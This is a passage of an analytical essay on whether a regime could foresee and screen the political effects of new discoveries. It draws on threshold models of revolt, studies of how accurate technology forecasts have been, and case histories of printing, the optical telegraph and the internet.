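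This is mildly encouraging for a screener because it suggests that a sophisticated threat has precursors that reviewers could watch for. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves before the simulation started, and Kauffman claims that nobody could write that list for the real world.

Suppose the screwdriver is a new invention and a reviewer has to decide whether to release it. The reviewer can easily assess the risk of stabbing, because a hard, pointed hand tool can injure one person at a time, as a kitchen knife can. The reviewer doesn't need to foresee that someone might make it into a fish spear, because a screwdriver used by hand delivers no more energy than the user's arm supplies. That limit applies to every direct physical use, including those nobody has thought of. Screening only has to give a warning, and for weapons a few broad measurements might be enough, such as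 how much energy a device releases, how far it reaches and how many people one user could harm.

Suppose that the regime sells radios that receive only the state station, and that screws hold their cases shut. With a screwdriver, people can open the case and retune the radio. This takes very little energy, but what they then hear could threaten the regime. The screwdriver matters only because another office chose screws instead of glue, so measuring the screwdriver would not reveal the threat.

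The reviewer might still catch it by working backwards. The regime could list the things it relies on, such as the closed radios, the electricity grid and the police network, and check whether each new result would defeat one of them. The list is finite, and checking against it would catch both the screwdriver and the battery. It would miss threats to anything the regime relied on without realizing it, such as villagers' belief that their neighbours are content.

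AI systems could do much of the imagining. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find new uses for objects, instructs a language model to write six uses for each part of an object, one ordinary and five for emergencies, and to say when each would fail. It also tells the model to leave out uses that are too rare to matter in practice, which is sensible for a benchmark, but a screener would want those uses. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) contains twenty problems in which the usual tool is missing. For instance, a swimming cap can carry water when there is no glass, but a fork or a flour sifter can't. These problems supply the goal and ask for the object, whereas a screener has the object and must think of the goal, which may belong to someone whose life is very unlike the screener's.

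These replies apply even if the regime has rivals, since a government can still measure a device or list its own weak points. Rivals make the list longer, because it must also include everything that keeps out foreign armies and broadcasts.

### Surprises that better officials might avoid

Many surprises come less from the limits of knowledge than from the people making the decision. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1936) discusses ignorance, but also error, which often comes from assuming that what worked last time will work again. People may also want one result so much that they ignore the others, which Merton calls the "imperious immediacy of interest", or their basic values may require an action whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example is Marx's prediction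 that wealth would become concentrated while workers grew poorer. It encouraged workers to organize, and their organizations slowed the process.

A screen is very vulnerable to this last problem. If the regime banned a battery because it would make villages independent, villagers everywhere would learn from the ban that the battery could do this. The regime could keep its reasons secret, but people would still wonder about them. It could also ban many harmless things so that no single ban revealed much, but those extra bans would be deliberate false alarms.

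Merton's list doesn't show that any particular effect is unforeseeable, so it is a weaker argument against a screen than Popper's or Kauffman's would be if they were right. Merton also points out that unforeseen consequences can be welcome. Some of the faults he describes seem correctable. AI reviewers with no stake in the army's budget need not share the army's hurry to get lighter batteries, and they could check whether an old rule of thumb still held. Values would be harder to correct, because the regime would choose reviewers who shared its own. A reviewer who had been taught that the people love their ruler might underestimate effects that arise from hatred of him.

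### Slow release and the Collingridge dilemma

Reviewers can't easily make up for limited foresight by releasing a result slowly, watching what happens and withdrawing it if necessary. David Collingridge explains why in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society could easily change it but can't tell what needs changing. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that societies lack this knowledge early on because young technologies are still changing. Many of their effects appear only when people build them into products, use them on a large scale and reorganize their lives around them.

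The dilemma is common but not universal. Its severity depends on whether the threat to the regime becomes visible before the country comes to depend on the new technology. If villages with batteries begin to defy the government within a year, and the country takes ten years to become dependent on batteries, the regime has nine years to act. If dependence comes first, the regime has no such period.

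Collingridge wanted decision-makers to choose options they could reverse, rather than try to forecast better. He blamed the inflexibility of mature technologies on entrenched interests, competition, long lead times and scale. A regime without rivals could do a lot about these causes. No competitor would force it to adopt a technology early, and it could try the battery in one province, lease batteries instead of selling them, and build them to stop working after two years unless a ministry renewed them. A regime with rivals could use the same methods, but would risk a foreign army having better batteries in the meantime.

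Slow release escapes the dilemma for some products but, like a ban, works poorly against anything people can make for themselves. The trials would also interfere with one another. If 10,000 results a year each needed a twenty-year trial, 200,000 trials would be running at once. A hundred provinces would each host 2,000 trials, and an official who saw unrest in one province would struggle to tell which invention had caused it.

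A regime also needs someone to tell it when a trial is going badly. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Audley Genus and Andy Stirling reconsider David Collingridge's work in light of current concerns about accountability and public engagement, and a regime would have selfish reasons to care about both. A governor who expects to be blamed for a revolt will report that the trial is going well. AI monitors might report more accurately, but they could report only what was already happening, and some political changes show almost no sign until they are nearly complete.

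### Hidden discontent

*Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), by the economist Timur Kuran, collects examples of revolutions that surprised nearly everyone. In early 1917 Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that the revolution in Russia would come too late for men of his age. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found that Iran was an island of stability. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled opposition leader, told his associates that the shah would suppress the unrest. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) adds the East European revolutions of 1989. In a survey a few months later, 76% of East Germans said that the revolution in their country had totally surprised them.

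Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike a regime pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public stand against the discomfort of lying about what they think. As more people join the opposition, joining becomes safer. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join.

Kuran illustrates this with groups of ten people. The table applies his numbers to two villages where the regime punishes protest by cutting off the electricity. In each village, a cheap battery makes one resident a little less afraid of a blackout, which lowers that person's threshold from two to one.

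| Village | Thresholds of the ten residents | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A, without the battery | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A, with the battery | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| B, without the battery | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| B, with the battery | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

In village A, one resident protests whatever the others do. Without the battery, nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to protest. With the battery, a second resident joins, which brings out a third, then a fourth, and so on until only the person with a threshold of ten is still at home. In village B, the battery also brings out a second resident, but the next is waiting for three people, so the protest stops at two. Before the battery arrives, an official who visits both villages sees one troublemaker and nine people who appear loyal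 in each.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that average opinion is a poor guide in such cases. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, they all riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only the person with a threshold of 0 riots. The spread of thresholds also matters. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation is 12, and everyone joins when it is 12.5.

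This is a harder problem for a screener than the screwdriver was. Even if reviewers knew everything villagers would do with the battery, they could not say whether it was dangerous, because that depends on thresholds no one has measured. These thresholds also make the trial in one province unreliable. If the province resembles village B, the reviewers will conclude that batteries are nearly harmless and release them in village A.

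A discovery can also weaken support for a regime long before anyone notices. Kuran suggests that television might change people's private preferences by showing them how other countries are governed. In his 1989 model, such a change can make a revolution possible but can't start one on its own, since even very discontented people wait for others to act. The trigger may be trivial. In Petrograd in February 1917, people were queuing because of rumours of a food shortage, a lockout had put 20,000 workers on the streets, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Four days later the dynasty had fallen. In a version of the ten-person example in Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…*, one person's bad encounter with the authorities is enough to make everybody protest. Investigators who traced a revolt to such an encounter might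 never consider the invention that had changed people's preferences beforehand.

### Warnings, and whether surveillance could supply them

A regime might try to measure how vulnerable it is to shocks in general, without predicting the effect of each discovery. Kuran defines a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the shift that a revolution would bring minus the size of the push needed to start it, both as shares of the largest possible shift. In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government, but if people came to believe that more than 50% did, opposition would grow to 80%. The potential is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. In another, everyone would join the opposition if people came to believe that more than 20% were opposed, so the potential is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A regime that could estimate this number could release inventions freely when the number was low and hold back anything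 unsettling when it was high.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives another reason to think that warnings are possible. Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them make occasional errors, so that the probability of joining rises smoothly as participation approaches a person's threshold *T*. The probability is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))), where *L* is the percentage already taking part and *m* is how strictly people follow their thresholds. A little randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because somebody usually joined by chance when participation stalled at a gap in the thresholds. The effect was much stronger in large groups. In a whole country, then, the outcome may depend less on one villager's threshold than on how strongly people want change, which is easier to estimate. But the same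 randomness could also start a protest in a group that had seemed permanently stuck, so a gap in the thresholds protects a regime less than it appears to.

Both replies assume that the regime can find out what people privately think. An ordinary citizen can't, because polling one's neighbours takes time and money and mostly benefits others. A government has more resources. Communist Czechoslovakia ran secret opinion polls, and a note in *Now out of Never* quotes its official bulletin warning poll-takers not to show the contents even to their friends. Total surveillance would reveal much more. Some of the shah's senior officials criticized his lavish celebrations of the Persian monarchy only among family and close friends, where microphones would have recorded them. A regime that recorded such conversations could know that most of its subjects hated it while each of them believed that few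 others did.

A regime that spied on all its citizens would still not know their thresholds for joining a revolt. People who know there are microphones in the kitchen stop complaining there, so surveillance may deepen the concealment it is supposed to remove. A threshold is also what a person would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet, not an opinion they already hold and hide. It depends on who else is in the street and whether the soldiers look willing to shoot, and many people probably don't know their own. In Petrograd, both friends and enemies of the tsar thought the army was reliable until the regiments fell apart on meeting the crowds.

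Surveillance would probably help the regime more by letting it act when its predictions failed. If the police in village A arrest the one resident with a threshold of zero before anyone sees the protest, nobody else joins, with or without the battery. New technology can disrupt this control for a while. *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019) reports that social media make it easier to mobilize people but become riskier for protesters as regimes learn to monitor the internet. An invention could therefore lower thresholds in its first years and raise them later, so a regime would have reason to delay it until the police were ready.

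Much of this depends on the absence of rivals. A foreign broadcaster could run its own survey and tell the public how many people were discontented, which is the fact the regime most needs to hide. In Kuran's model, foreign money can also help the opposition reward its supporters. Kuran thinks the shah relaxed his controls partly to forestall pressure from President Carter's human rights campaign, and that relaxing them helped the opposition grow. A world regime would have no foreign government to pressure it in this way.

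With a loyal automated army, a regime could also ignore nine protesters in a village. Kuran's argument would then apply mainly to the people whose cooperation the regime still needed, perhaps a council of ten who could replace the ruler. They would have strong reasons to hide their views. Chance behaviour would also do less to make such a small group predictable than it does for a large population, so a discovery that changed one member's mind might matter a great deal.

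## Scored forecasts and studies of how research reaches use

A reviewer who says that a new battery will not weaken the government is making a forecast. Since the 1970s, researchers have checked several collections of old forecasts against what happened. These checks give a rough idea of how often informed people are right about new technology and its consequences, though none of the collections came from a government vetting its science.

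### Predicting a technology and predicting its effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with later events. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific field didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

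Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself. A reviewer who already has the battery only has to predict its effects, which is the task people did worse at. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewer, because someone predicting the effects of television in 1900 had no television to examine. But it suggests that appointing better chemists would not be enough to solve a regime's problem.

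The best-known set of scored predictions comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technical experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% passed, with an average rating of "Okay" or better. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

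About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication passed, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The successful forecast of cheap communication would help a regime prepare for it, but did not cover what people would do to their governments with it.

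Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but points out that they gave odds of up to five to one to a separate list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought each of the 100 innovations on the main list more than 83% likely. Such overconfidence is a particular danger for a regime, which would decide how strict to be partly from its reviewers' estimates of their own reliability.

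### Why success rates range from 14% to 76%

Three later studies reached very different results. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the number of years ahead made a significant difference to accuracy. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

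Carie Mullins, who also worked on that study, then led a larger one for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) drew 761 usable forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents. They covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. Her team could determine the outcomes of 435. After excluding 12 extreme errors from the statistical analysis, it found that 152 of the remaining 423 forecasts (36%) had succeeded.

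*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is much more encouraging. It collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five writers from the 1990s, one of whom had put his in a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts' accuracy at 76% on average. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeats the figure and recommends that NATO use such forecasts to plan its research.

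| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Came true or was on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts in six fields | Happened close to the predicted date | 36% |
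| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies predicted for 2020 | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Fye's and Mullins's teams both allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so something predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, and required only that a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. A panel at the RAND Corporation predicted in 1964 that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. Under Mullins's rule the forecast is a failure, because the weapon appeared 42 years too early, but under a rule like Kott and Perconti's it is a success.

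Their more generous rule is arguably closer to what a screener needs, since a regime cares more about whether a weapon will exist than about the exact year. But it doesn't measure importance. They deliberately avoided asking how widely armies had adopted a technology or what difference it made, because that depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out, though a screener has to consider all of these.

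Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found that forecasts about information did best, averaging 87% for sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. The lowest score, 50%, was for weapons aimed at targets in plain view. One reason is that the forecasters contradicted one another. One forecast was that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, another was that no aircraft or vehicle would, and two more conflicted in a similar way about lasers. These four of the group's nine forecasts were therefore almost bound to average about 50%, however much the forecasters knew.

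### Time horizons and methods

Mullins reports that forecasts more than 20 years ahead were as successful as ten-year forecasts, which seems to contradict Fye and colleagues. But an allowance of 30% gives long forecasts a much bigger target. A ten-year forecast has to hit a period of seven years, while a thirty-year forecast has nineteen. Mullins's appendix gives the chance that a random guess would succeed at each length, assuming the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. Averaging those chances over the lengths in each group gives the last column here:

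| Length of forecast | Forecasts that succeeded | Random guesses that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 31% |

The success rate stays level only because the target grows with the length of the forecast. Ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, but the longest did only slightly better. The two studies agree that foresight declines with time, but they disagree about how bad long forecasts are, since Fye's team used the same growing target and found a success rate of 14%. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. In Mullins's sample, 68% of the forecasts in one NASA report succeeded, compared with 16% in the RAND study.

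The choice of documents also makes it hard to say which method works best. Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 17%. But 60 of her 61 expert forecasts came from the same RAND study, so she was largely comparing that study with a few others. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and that numerical methods were better at predicting when. But in Mullins's sample, only about a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with two-thirds of those based on numerical trends.

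Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but her test doesn't show this for expert opinion. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the data ruled that out. The experts' 17% was below the 21% she calculated for a guess, but 58 forecasts were too few to show that they did worse than guessing. When she repeats the test in the appendix with the extreme errors included, the *p*-value for expert opinion is 0.04, which by the usual standard means the experts did worse than guessing.

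A regime should therefore use trends where it has them. It could plot the price of batteries to estimate when villagers will be able to afford one. There is no comparable series for how villagers will feel about the government once they have a battery. The closest field in Mullins's sample is the economy, which also depends on how millions of people behave. Only 18% of economic forecasts succeeded, the lowest rate of the six fields.

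### Forecasters choose their questions

The most serious limit of all these studies is that the forecasters chose what to predict, while a screener has to judge whatever arrives. Kahn and Wiener could leave out any invention they had no opinion about. Kott and Perconti removed forecasts that were too vague to score and all those about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also note that they didn't count technologies that appeared without being predicted, and that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes.

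Their 76% is therefore not the share of new technologies that forecasters saw coming. Suppose 62 of the 81 predicted technologies appeared, along with 200 others that none of the five authors had mentioned. The authors would then have foreseen fewer than a quarter of the technologies that appeared. The 200 is invented, but estimating how much a regime would miss requires the real number, which nobody has measured.

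A screener has to think of a discovery's uses, but doesn't have to foresee the discovery. A screener who lists five uses for a battery and judges all five correctly will have a perfect forecasting record, even if a sixth use that they didn't list brings down the government.

The studies also leave out the kinds of forecast that screeners would make most often. Mullins excluded statements of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable, which would rule out "because of this battery, the villages will stop fearing blackouts". She also had no forecasts that something would not happen before a given date, although every verdict of "safe" is a forecast of that kind. Kott and Perconti describe one small exception. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18,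 and someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019, Open Philanthropy) gives further reasons why it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. Many are too imprecise to score, and the information needed to score a precise one may be impossible to find. Mullins's team had to give up on 43% of its usable forecasts, partly for lack of time. Muehlhauser adds that few studies can show which factors made a forecast accurate, and that modern forecasters may use better training and methods than the people in these samples. A regime could avoid some of these problems by making its reviewers, human or AI, write precise predictions with probabilities and dates, but it would still learn nothing about the results it suppressed.

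### The telephone

The telephone is an unusually well-studied test of whether people foresaw a technology's social effects. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War to find out who had foreseen the telephone's effects and by what methods.

Alexander Graham Bell described the future telephone system well. In 1878, when most telephones connected two fixed places, he wrote to the organizers of a new telephone company about central offices that would link homes, shops and factories, with further lines between cities. Bell was helping to build the network, so he could make his forecast come true. A reviewer who only reads other people's papers would lack that advantage, though a regime that built its own networks would have some of it.

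Predictions about society came from other people and were less reliable. Predictions that the telephone would defeat crime, for example, came mostly from journalists and reformers rather than from the companies developing it or experts in policing. They were wrong because a telephone helps criminals plan as well as helping victims call the police.

Some people who knew the communications business badly misjudged the telephone. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes how William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876. His company had more than 7,000 telegraph offices and sent nearly 20 million messages that year, and he is said to have asked what use it could make of "an electrical toy". Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent, had written in 1875 that the talking telegraph had no commercial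 value at present. Such stories are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, since nobody collects stories about executives who correctly turned down useless gadgets. They do show that owning an established system is a poor qualification for judging its replacement. A regime would be in Orton's position with every discovery that might replace something it controlled.

Many early observers thought the telephone would be used for broadcasting. Bell demonstrated it in 1876 with Hamlet's soliloquy, and in 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that sent news, parliamentary reports and evening concerts to more than 6,000 subscribers. A censor visiting it might have gladly approved the telephone as a way for one office to address thousands of homes. Then radio made telephone broadcasting obsolete, leaving the telephone for private conversation, which is much harder for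 a government to control. The censor would have been wrong because he didn't know about a later invention, as in the earlier example of the battery and the hidden transmitter.

Even a century later, the telephone's social effects were hard to identify, and historians and social scientists had written surprisingly little about them. American Heritage quotes Pool's remark that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". His introduction to *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977) gives examples of opposing effects. The telephone lets an organization spread authority among distant offices, but it also lets headquarters supervise those offices constantly. A regime that asked whether the telephone would strengthen the centre or the provinces could have received good arguments for both answers, and experience would not have settled which was right.

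### Forecasts of political instability

Kuran's measure of a regime's vulnerability requires knowledge of people's private opinions, but political scientists have had some success forecasting instability from public statistics. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) studied the outbreak of civil wars and the collapse of democracies worldwide from 1955 to 2003. With a two-year lead, its model was over 80% accurate in distinguishing countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

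The model uses only a few facts about a country: its type of political system, its infant mortality, whether many of its neighbours are at war and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The political system matters most, and the most dangerous kind is a partial democracy split into hostile factions. Any government could do this calculation without a secret police.

Because instability is rare, most of the model's warnings would be false even at 80% accuracy. Suppose 3 of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and the model correctly classifies 80% of the unstable countries and 80% of the stable ones. It would flag two or three of the unstable countries and about 31 stable ones, so only about 1 warning in 14 would be right. A regime could accept this error rate if a warning only meant holding back unsettling inventions for a couple of years, but such a warning would be a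 poor reason to stop research.

The model also can't identify which discovery to hold back, because it contains no measure of new technology. A discovery could also make the model's results misleading. If cheap batteries kept vaccines cold and so reduced infant mortality, the calculated risk would fall even while the villages were becoming harder to control. And if a regime never changed its political system, the most important variable would stay the same every year and provide little warning.

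Models of this kind also lose accuracy. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020), in *The Future Is a Moving Target*, applied the same model to different periods and found that its performance varied greatly. It performed best from 1995 to 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010 and surprised many specialists, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of armed conflict and non-violent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

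This is a problem for a regime that hopes to tune a screen once and keep it for thousands of years. The regime would have to keep updating its model, which requires new examples of governments falling. Goldstone and colleagues could learn from crises in many countries, but a world regime would have only its own provinces to learn from, and a riot in a province that the central army can reach within hours is not much like the fall of an independent state.

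Long-range political forecasts are more accurate on some subjects than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts reached further ahead, on subjects where specialists had no advantage.

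The contrast makes sense, since a nuclear programme takes years and needs large factories, while a state can break up in months. It suggests that expert reviewers would be more useful to a regime for judging weapons that are hard to build than for judging the loyalty of its provinces. But these experts estimated only the chance that something would happen. A screener has to estimate how much a particular invention would change that chance, and the change may be much smaller than the error in the original estimate.

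### From a paper to a use

A reviewer at the moment of publication also has to deal with the distance between a result and its eventual use. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) measured this distance by following citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from the patent, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent by such a chain, usually in two to four steps.

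A regime therefore can't save much work by examining only the papers that might lead to technology, because most papers with any influence do. It also can't expect to find the eventual use in the paper. If the path takes three steps, two more papers and a patent have to appear before the use does, and none of them exists when the reviewer reads the first paper.

Each of those later papers also has to pass the screen, and the last reviewer in the chain sees something much closer to a product. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers cited directly by patents tended to be unusually influential within science, so a regime with few good reviewers might concentrate them on such papers. But if it waits until then, the earlier results will already be in libraries and textbooks. If the last step is easy, somebody may take it without writing a paper. A citation is also only a rough sign of dependence,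 since inventors cite some papers they didn't need and leave out others they did.

The wait can be very long. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers, published over more than a century, for ones that attracted little notice for years and then became important. To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divide the gap between the line and the actual number of citations by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none), then add up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores zero, while one that nobody cites for fifty years and that then gets 100 citations in a single year scores 2,450.

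Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays before papers become widely cited, with no clear boundary between long-delayed papers and ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had thought long-delayed papers were rare. One example is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. It became widely cited only in the 1990s, when physicists were starting to use the effect it describes to process and send information. A censor in 1935 who worried about secret communication would have had no reason to stop a philosophical argument about measurement.

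Many of the delayed papers became important in a field other than their own. A regime that sends chemistry to chemists and physics to physicists may therefore miss a danger that someone in another office could see. Nor can it safely dismiss a paper just because nobody has cited it for twenty years. AI reviewers could reread the whole archive whenever a field changed, which no human office could do, but by then people outside the regime might have copies.

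Much about a medicine can remain unknown even after years of testing. *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) examines new uses that emerged for drugs already on the market. In biology, an exaptation is a feature that takes on a function it did not evolve for, as feathers did if they first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. About 42% of the new drug uses were exaptations. Sildenafil is a familiar example of a drug with more than one use. Pfizer first tested it for angina, began selling it for impotence in 1998 and later sold it for high blood pressure in the lungs.

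The other 58% of new uses were closer to what the drugs already did, so a careful reviewer might have guessed many of them. New uses are also easier to predict for drugs than for most discoveries, because drugs all act on the human body and companies test them on thousands of people before release. A regime could learn about unexpected uses by watching what doctors prescribe, but only after it had released the drug.

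## Case histories of communication, weapons and biological technologies

Case histories resemble a screener's problem more closely than scored forecasts do, because each follows one technology from the first opinions about it to its political effects. The ten cases here come from communication, weapons and biology. The main questions for each are who judged the technology early, what they expected, what happened, and how long the effect took to appear.

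### Printing

The Catholic Church was one of the first large customers for printing. Johannes Gutenberg developed movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1454 he was printing indulgences, certificates that released the buyer from punishment for sins. An indulgence was a standard form with blanks for the name and date, so it was well suited to the press. Print runs reached the thousands, and one came to at least 190,000 copies, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Gutenberg Indulgence, 1454*. EBSCO's *Printing and Censorship* notes that Church authorities called the press a gift of God.

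Some bishops saw further uses for printing. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* describes Rudolf of Scherenberg, who wanted every priest in his diocese to use the same texts. In 1477 he commissioned printed instructions for correcting the old manuscripts by hand, but six years later 250 copies were still in stock. In 1479 he had the prayer book itself printed, so that every copy would be identical. He also used printed broadsheets to argue his side in a feud over an estate.

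In March 1485 the Archbishop of Mainz, Berthold of Henneberg, banned the translation of any work into German, and the sale of such translations, unless scholars from Mainz or Erfurt had examined it first. Offenders faced excommunication, fines and the loss of their books. Rudolf, who also saw the danger, had the edict printed for his own diocese. Berthold thought German too poor a language for theology, and expected uneducated readers to misunderstand the Bible. His ban covered every subject, but he had very few reviewers. In a letter sent with the edict, he told the Frankfurt council to appoint "one or two doctors" to examine all the books at the city's fair.

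Berthold was partly right. Martin Luther published a German New Testament in 1522, exactly the kind of book Berthold had feared. But Luther's quarrel with Rome had begun in 1517 over indulgences, which the Church itself issued as printed forms and nobody had thought to screen. The edict also covered too small an area. At least 30 cities had presses by 1470, and more than 240 places by 1500, according to Bridwell Library's *Printed Antecedents*. Wittenberg, where Luther worked, was outside the province of Mainz.

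An official in Würzburg in 1476 would have had better reason to worry about sermons than about printing. That year Hans Böhm, a shepherd and musician, preached against the clergy and promised an end to taxes. Kawohl reports that he allegedly drew crowds of up to 40,000 before the authorities burned him at the stake. Preachers, princes and anger at Rome also contributed to the Reformation, and only statistical comparisons between towns can show how much printing added.

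### The optical telegraph

From 1794 the French state sent messages by optical telegraph. Each station had movable beams whose positions stood for coded signs, and the crew of the next station, five to ten kilometres away, copied them. A message from Paris reached Lyon in a few hours, while the post took three days. The network eventually had 556 stations and covered 4,800 kilometres, according to History of Information. According to Hauber's *Komplott und Kommunikation*, only senior officials could send messages, and only the telegraph directors in the main cities had the codebooks.

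The regime had built a telegraph system that worked for whoever held Paris. This political weakness showed in 1815, when Napoleon escaped from exile and marched on the city. On the day he took it, the telegraph administration promised him that it would restore the broken lines. Two days later, officials in Lyon posted the telegraphed news of his arrival. The royalist writer Louis de Bonald concluded that every means of communication would always serve revolution. After the revolution of 1830, Chateaubriand complained that the French had learned by telegraph, to their astonishment, that they had given themselves a new king.

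Lyon's silk weavers revolted in 1831 and again in April 1834, when they took control of the city and destroyed the telegraph station. Adrien de Gasparin, the city's prefect in 1834, was interior minister by January 1837. That month he told the deputies that recent risings had failed partly because the rebels had no long-distance communication of their own. A businessman had already tried to open a private line from Paris to Rouen, and speculators had tampered with the state's lines to send stock prices. Parliament passed a state monopoly on telegraphy with few votes against. The law came into force in May 1837, and the telecommunications monopoly that grew out of it lasted until the 1990s.

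Officials foresaw a political effect more clearly in this case than in the other nine, but their task was easy. They had used the telegraph for 43 years and had seen it carry news of two changes of regime. A private line would also have been hard to hide, since its stations had to be visible for miles. The rebel-run network they feared never appeared. The weavers could wreck a station but lacked the means to use one, and because the law prohibited private networks after 1837, there is no way to know whether one would have helped later rebels. The minister may even have overrated the telegraph. Bad weather caused the several days' silence from Lyon that alarmed the government in 1831.

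### The internet

The internet began as ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency opened in 1969 so that scientists could share computers. Two of the people behind it, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, had predicted in 1968 that people would form online communities around common interests instead of places. They were right about how people would use the network, but they did not predict which governments the communities would support or attack.

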